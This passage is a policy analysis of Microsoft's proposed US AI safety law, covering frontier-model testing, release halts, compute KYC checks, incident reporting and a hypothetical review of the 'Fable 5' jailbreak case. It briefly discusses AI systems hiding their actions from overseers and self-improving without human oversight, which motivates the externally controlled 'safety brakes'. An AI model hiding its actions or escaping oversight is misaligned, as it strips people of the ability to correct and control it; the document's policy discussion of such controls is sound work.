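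Smith's emphasis did change. In July he talked about businesses that couldn't plan and foreign customers who feared losing their supply. The executive summary of Microsoft's white paper is mainly about public safety and doesn't assure foreign customers that Washington won't cut them off.

### What Microsoft wants Congress to do

#### Test the strongest models and stop dangerous releases

Microsoft wants models tested by their developers, by qualified outsiders and, for the most serious risks, by the government. Government testing before release would be mandatory only for models at what the company calls the "true frontier". Microsoft argues that these models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that the government's expertise and sensitive data are especially useful for examining them. Governments would write the safety and robustness standards, drawing on industry practice but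 keeping control of the important decisions.

Smith wants officials to have "explicit legal authority" to halt or delay a release they consider too dangerous. In his speech he proposed giving an executive agency the power to impose safety standards, much as the Food and Drug Administration vets and approves drugs. He also asked the government to hire more people with expertise in AI safety. A system in which developers must submit to testing and an agency may then refuse the release is very close to the licensing regime Smith supported in 2023.

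Microsoft's proposal would exempt open-weight models from government testing. The company wants to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet, according to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026). The White House's unpublished framework reportedly contains the same exemption, even though nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. If an open-weight model reached the frontier, its developer could release it without government testing while a rival with an equally strong closed model waited for approval.

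As part of its answer, Microsoft wants governments and industry to fix software flaws and strengthen critical infrastructure before dangerous AI abilities developed at the frontier spread more widely. This is sensible in any case, but it only works if there is enough time before they spread, and a law can't guarantee that.

#### Put some uses off limits

Smith would bar private companies from building AI designed to break encryption and from pursuing "autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited compute", in which AI systems keep building stronger successors without meaningful human oversight.

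Both bans would be hard to write. Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, so a broad version of the first ban could stop them from finding weaknesses and repairing them. A narrow ban on AI "designed" to break ciphers might miss a general model that can do the same work. The second ban, read literally, would cover nobody, because no company has unlimited computing power.

The executive summary is more cautious than Smith's post on this point. It proposes an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. For AI research done by AI systems, it proposes boundaries that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase, while research that people direct would stay legal. That seems more workable than an outright ban, although someone would still have to decide where each boundary lies.

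#### Prepare stronger measures in advance

Microsoft also wants Congress to authorise a series of measures before anyone needs them. Officials would start by asking for more information, testing, safeguards or monitoring, or by setting conditions on how a company deploys a model. If those steps weren't enough, they could restrict access to computing power or allow "stronger public control".

Smith went further on the business channel CNBC. Looking ahead to 2029 or 2030, he said, "maybe that compute should be in a national lab" instead of at Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business or Anthropic. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a limit would cost it money. That makes this part of the plan harder to dismiss as self-serving, although the suggestion is tentative and costs Microsoft no money now.

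#### Check customers and control AI agents

Cloud providers and others would have to run Know Your Customer (KYC) checks on anyone who gets frontier-scale computing power or special access to high-risk capabilities. They would identify each customer and whoever ultimately controls it, then watch for signs of misuse. Microsoft compares this to the anti-money-laundering rules that banks adopted after the 11 September 2001 attacks, according to *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026).

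The new plan renames October's emergency brakes "safety brakes" and applies them to all "high-consequence systems". Microsoft had proposed safety brakes in 2023 for AI that controls critical infrastructure, as GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* reported. Someone outside the system would control the brake, which could pause, isolate or shut down unauthorised activity. Outside control matters because a system that hides its actions can't be trusted to stop itself. Every AI agent would also need its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and no more permissions than its task requires.

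#### Report incidents and cooperate abroad

Microsoft divides incident response into three parts. Companies would have to report critical incidents and work with governments to contain them, and they would have a protected way to share vulnerabilities and near misses. The separation is useful because a company that expects punishment for every near miss has a reason not to look for them.

Governments would accept each other's tests where the requirements and methods were equivalent. They would also hold joint exercises for severe incidents and agree on minimum KYC checks. These checks would keep customers rejected by an American cloud provider from going to a less careful one in another country. Mutual recognition would help American developers sell abroad without repeating tests in each country, but it would not stop the US government from withdrawing a model.

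### How the Fable 5 case would have gone under the proposal

If Congress had passed such a law before June 2026 and Fable 5 had counted as a "true frontier" model, it would have settled some steps of the case and left others to officials' discretion.

1. **Trigger: partly settled.** Amazon could have used a protected channel to report the jailbreak, so its chief executive would have had less need to raise it with the Treasury secretary. The executive summary doesn't specify what kind of report would justify government action.

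2. **Test: settled in form, but not in substance.** Government testing would have been compulsory instead of voluntary, with a standard to measure the model against. If the standard had allowed narrow jailbreaks, Fable 5 would probably have passed. If it had required safeguards that nobody could ever bypass, no current model would. Microsoft leaves that choice to the government.

3. **Decision: mostly left to discretion.** One agency would have decided, instead of half a dozen senior officials on the phone. But Microsoft has not named the agency, Mills noted, and "too dangerous" is a very broad test. Smith's power to halt also concerns a release, and Fable 5 was already on sale. The agency could more clearly have set new conditions on its deployment, such as a better classifier, while customers went on using it.

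4. **Notice: left to discretion.** The summary contains no minimum warning for a developer and no period in which customers could move their work to another model.

5. **Publication: partly settled.** Anyone could have read the statute, so House members would not have had to ask which law Commerce was using. The summary doesn't require officials to publish an individual order or the evidence for it.

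6. **Appeal: not covered, though ordinary law would help.** A new safety law would not share export law's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act unless Congress copied it, so Anthropic could probably have argued in court that the agency had ignored evidence about weaker models.

7. **Restoration: settled in principle.** A halt would last until the developer met the safety requirements, whereas Commerce could lift or restore its controls as it chose. But without a deadline for checking the developer's work, a model could meet the requirements in a week and stay off the market for a month.

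The proposal would also have applied any halt on safety grounds to everyone. The June order, oddly, allowed Americans to use the models but not, for example, a British engineer in Seattle.

KYC checks would have been more useful for Mythos 5, because officials were worried about a South Korean partner with suspected ties to China. Anthropic would have had a legal duty to find out who controlled that partner. The summary doesn't specify which ties should disqualify a customer, so the company and the government might have had the same argument with better information.

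Congress would fill several of the gaps if it took Smith's comparison with the FDA literally. By law, the FDA has 180 days to approve an application for a new drug or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree on more time. If a drug already on sale becomes an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have lost Fable 5 just as quickly in June, but would have been entitled to a hearing soon afterwards.

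The comparison with the FDA works less well for timing. Drug reviews often take most of a year, and a leading AI company may release several models in that time. Smith presumably wants a regulator with the FDA's authority but faster reviews, which is a reason for Congress to write a much shorter deadline into the law.

### The missing thresholds

Many of the plan's duties depend on terms that the executive summary and Smith's quoted remarks don't define precisely.

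| Term | What depends on it | What Congress or an agency would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "True frontier" | Which models need government testing | Whether to use training compute, test scores or a comparison with the best current models |
| "Too dangerous" | When officials may stop a release | Which harms count, how likely they must be, and whether it matters that other models can do the same |
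| "Frontier-scale compute" | Which cloud customers need checks | An amount of computing power |
| "Meaningful human oversight" | Which AI research stays legal | How closely a person must direct and check the work |
| "Critical incidents" | What companies must report | How serious an incident must be, and how soon to report it |
| "High-consequence systems" | Which systems need a safety brake | Which uses count, and who controls the brake |

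Some of these would be fairly easy to fill in. The November rule on remote access to chips already contains a figure for a significant amount of computing power, and California's 2025 law on frontier models set a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. "Too dangerous" is much harder, because that was what officials and Anthropic disagreed about in June.

Lobbyists often leave such details to legislators, and Microsoft admits that its framework doesn't "provide every answer". But Smith complained in July that the existing rules were incomplete, and a law that copied the executive summary would be incomplete too, although it would be public.

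### Criticism of the proposal

In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) accused Microsoft of double standards and of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft is not known to have responded publicly.

If accused of double standards, Microsoft can point to the parts of the white paper about its own testing, its work against misuse and its preparations for incidents. It also agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. But these are mostly Microsoft's own descriptions of its work, so they don't show that it meets the standards it wants to impose. Microsoft could introduce stricter KYC checks and outside safety brakes without waiting for Congress, and legislators could reasonably ask how much of this it has done.

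A company can still support a rule it doesn't yet follow. If safety measures cost money and competitors skip them, each company has a reason to wait until the law applies to everyone. Smith made a similar argument, saying that companies competing for customers can't regulate themselves effectively and that the industry "will not save itself". ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models over safety concerns in recent months, so competition doesn't rule out restraint, but customers and governments can't count on other companies to do the same.

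The criticism that Microsoft's proposals would hold back smaller competitors is weak against the testing rules, which would exempt open-weight models and any model below the frontier. It is stronger against the know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would cost a small cloud provider proportionately more than Microsoft.

The frontier threshold could also favour Microsoft. If mandatory testing applied only at the "true frontier" and Microsoft's own models fell just short of it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might have to go through testing while Microsoft did not. But Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it would still lose business if officials stopped one. A fixed capability threshold would reduce Microsoft's advantage, since its models would have to pass the same test once they reached it.

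Officials could also misuse the power. The James Madison Institute warned in May about a political choke point, and its warning applies strongly to an agency that could stop any frontier release it considered too dangerous.

Microsoft's supporters could reply that officials held back models from two companies in June without any such law, so the government can already do this and a statute could limit it. That reply works only if the statute contains those limits. In June, lawyers' doubts about the export order gave Anthropic at least a possibility of winning in court, and explicit authority would remove much of that doubt. Without a clear test, deadlines and a quick appeal, the statute would strengthen the government's position and leave businesses about as unable to plan as before.

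### Anthropic's request and the bills in Congress

Anthropic had asked for those limits more directly, calling in June for a fair and transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, and later for rules that applied equally to every frontier developer. A good law would need to set out both how officials should use the power, which was Anthropic's main focus, and which powers they should have, which Microsoft has covered in more detail.

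The two companies may disagree about open-weight models. Once an open-weight model reached the frontier, exempting all such models would be hard to reconcile with equal rules for every frontier developer.

The existing bill closest to Microsoft's plan is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Smith had backed an earlier framework from the same two senators. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

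The bill is more specific than Microsoft's executive summary because it names the department and gives a threshold. It requires developers to take part in the programme before they release a model, but it doesn't require a good result. Smith wants officials to be able to stop a model that does badly, which is a bigger power and needs a better appeal procedure.

Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, is preparing another AI safety bill and wants it to include a kill switch, according to a summary in Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026). He was one of the four House members who questioned the Anthropic order in June. A kill switch that stopped an out-of-control system would resemble Microsoft's safety brake, while one that officials could use against a model they thought too risky would resemble the power to halt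 a release that Microsoft has proposed.

Lieu said federal AI rules should work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. HIPAA's privacy rules set a national minimum and let states protect patients more strictly. If Lieu has that feature in mind, companies that want a single national standard may oppose him. Congress has already debated limiting state AI rules, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them.

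The Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on remote use of controlled technology, would not create a safety test or a procedure for releasing models. If Congress passed only this bill, officials would have a firmer basis for another order like the one in June, but Smith's complaint about the rules would remain unaddressed.

Smith wants a comprehensive, bipartisan law in the first half of 2027. Microsoft published the white paper ahead of a discussion he had planned with members of the new Congress, according to The Daily Chronicle's *‘Evading human control’* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed. To meet Smith's timeline, the new Congress would have less than six months to agree on an agency, a threshold and the role of the states.

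A law on that timetable looked unlikely in early December. There is some interest in both parties, including from two Republicans, Hawley and Jay Obernolte, who released his own package of AI legislation in June. But President Trump opposes robust regulation, and a bill needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A narrow requirement to take part in government testing has a better chance than the full programme, because the leading companies already take part voluntarily.

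Smith told the *Financial Times* that lawmakers seemed resigned to an AI catastrophe, and wrote that leaders often said in private that nobody would do what was necessary until after one. If those leaders are right, the timing of a law will depend more on the next serious accident than on Microsoft's white paper.
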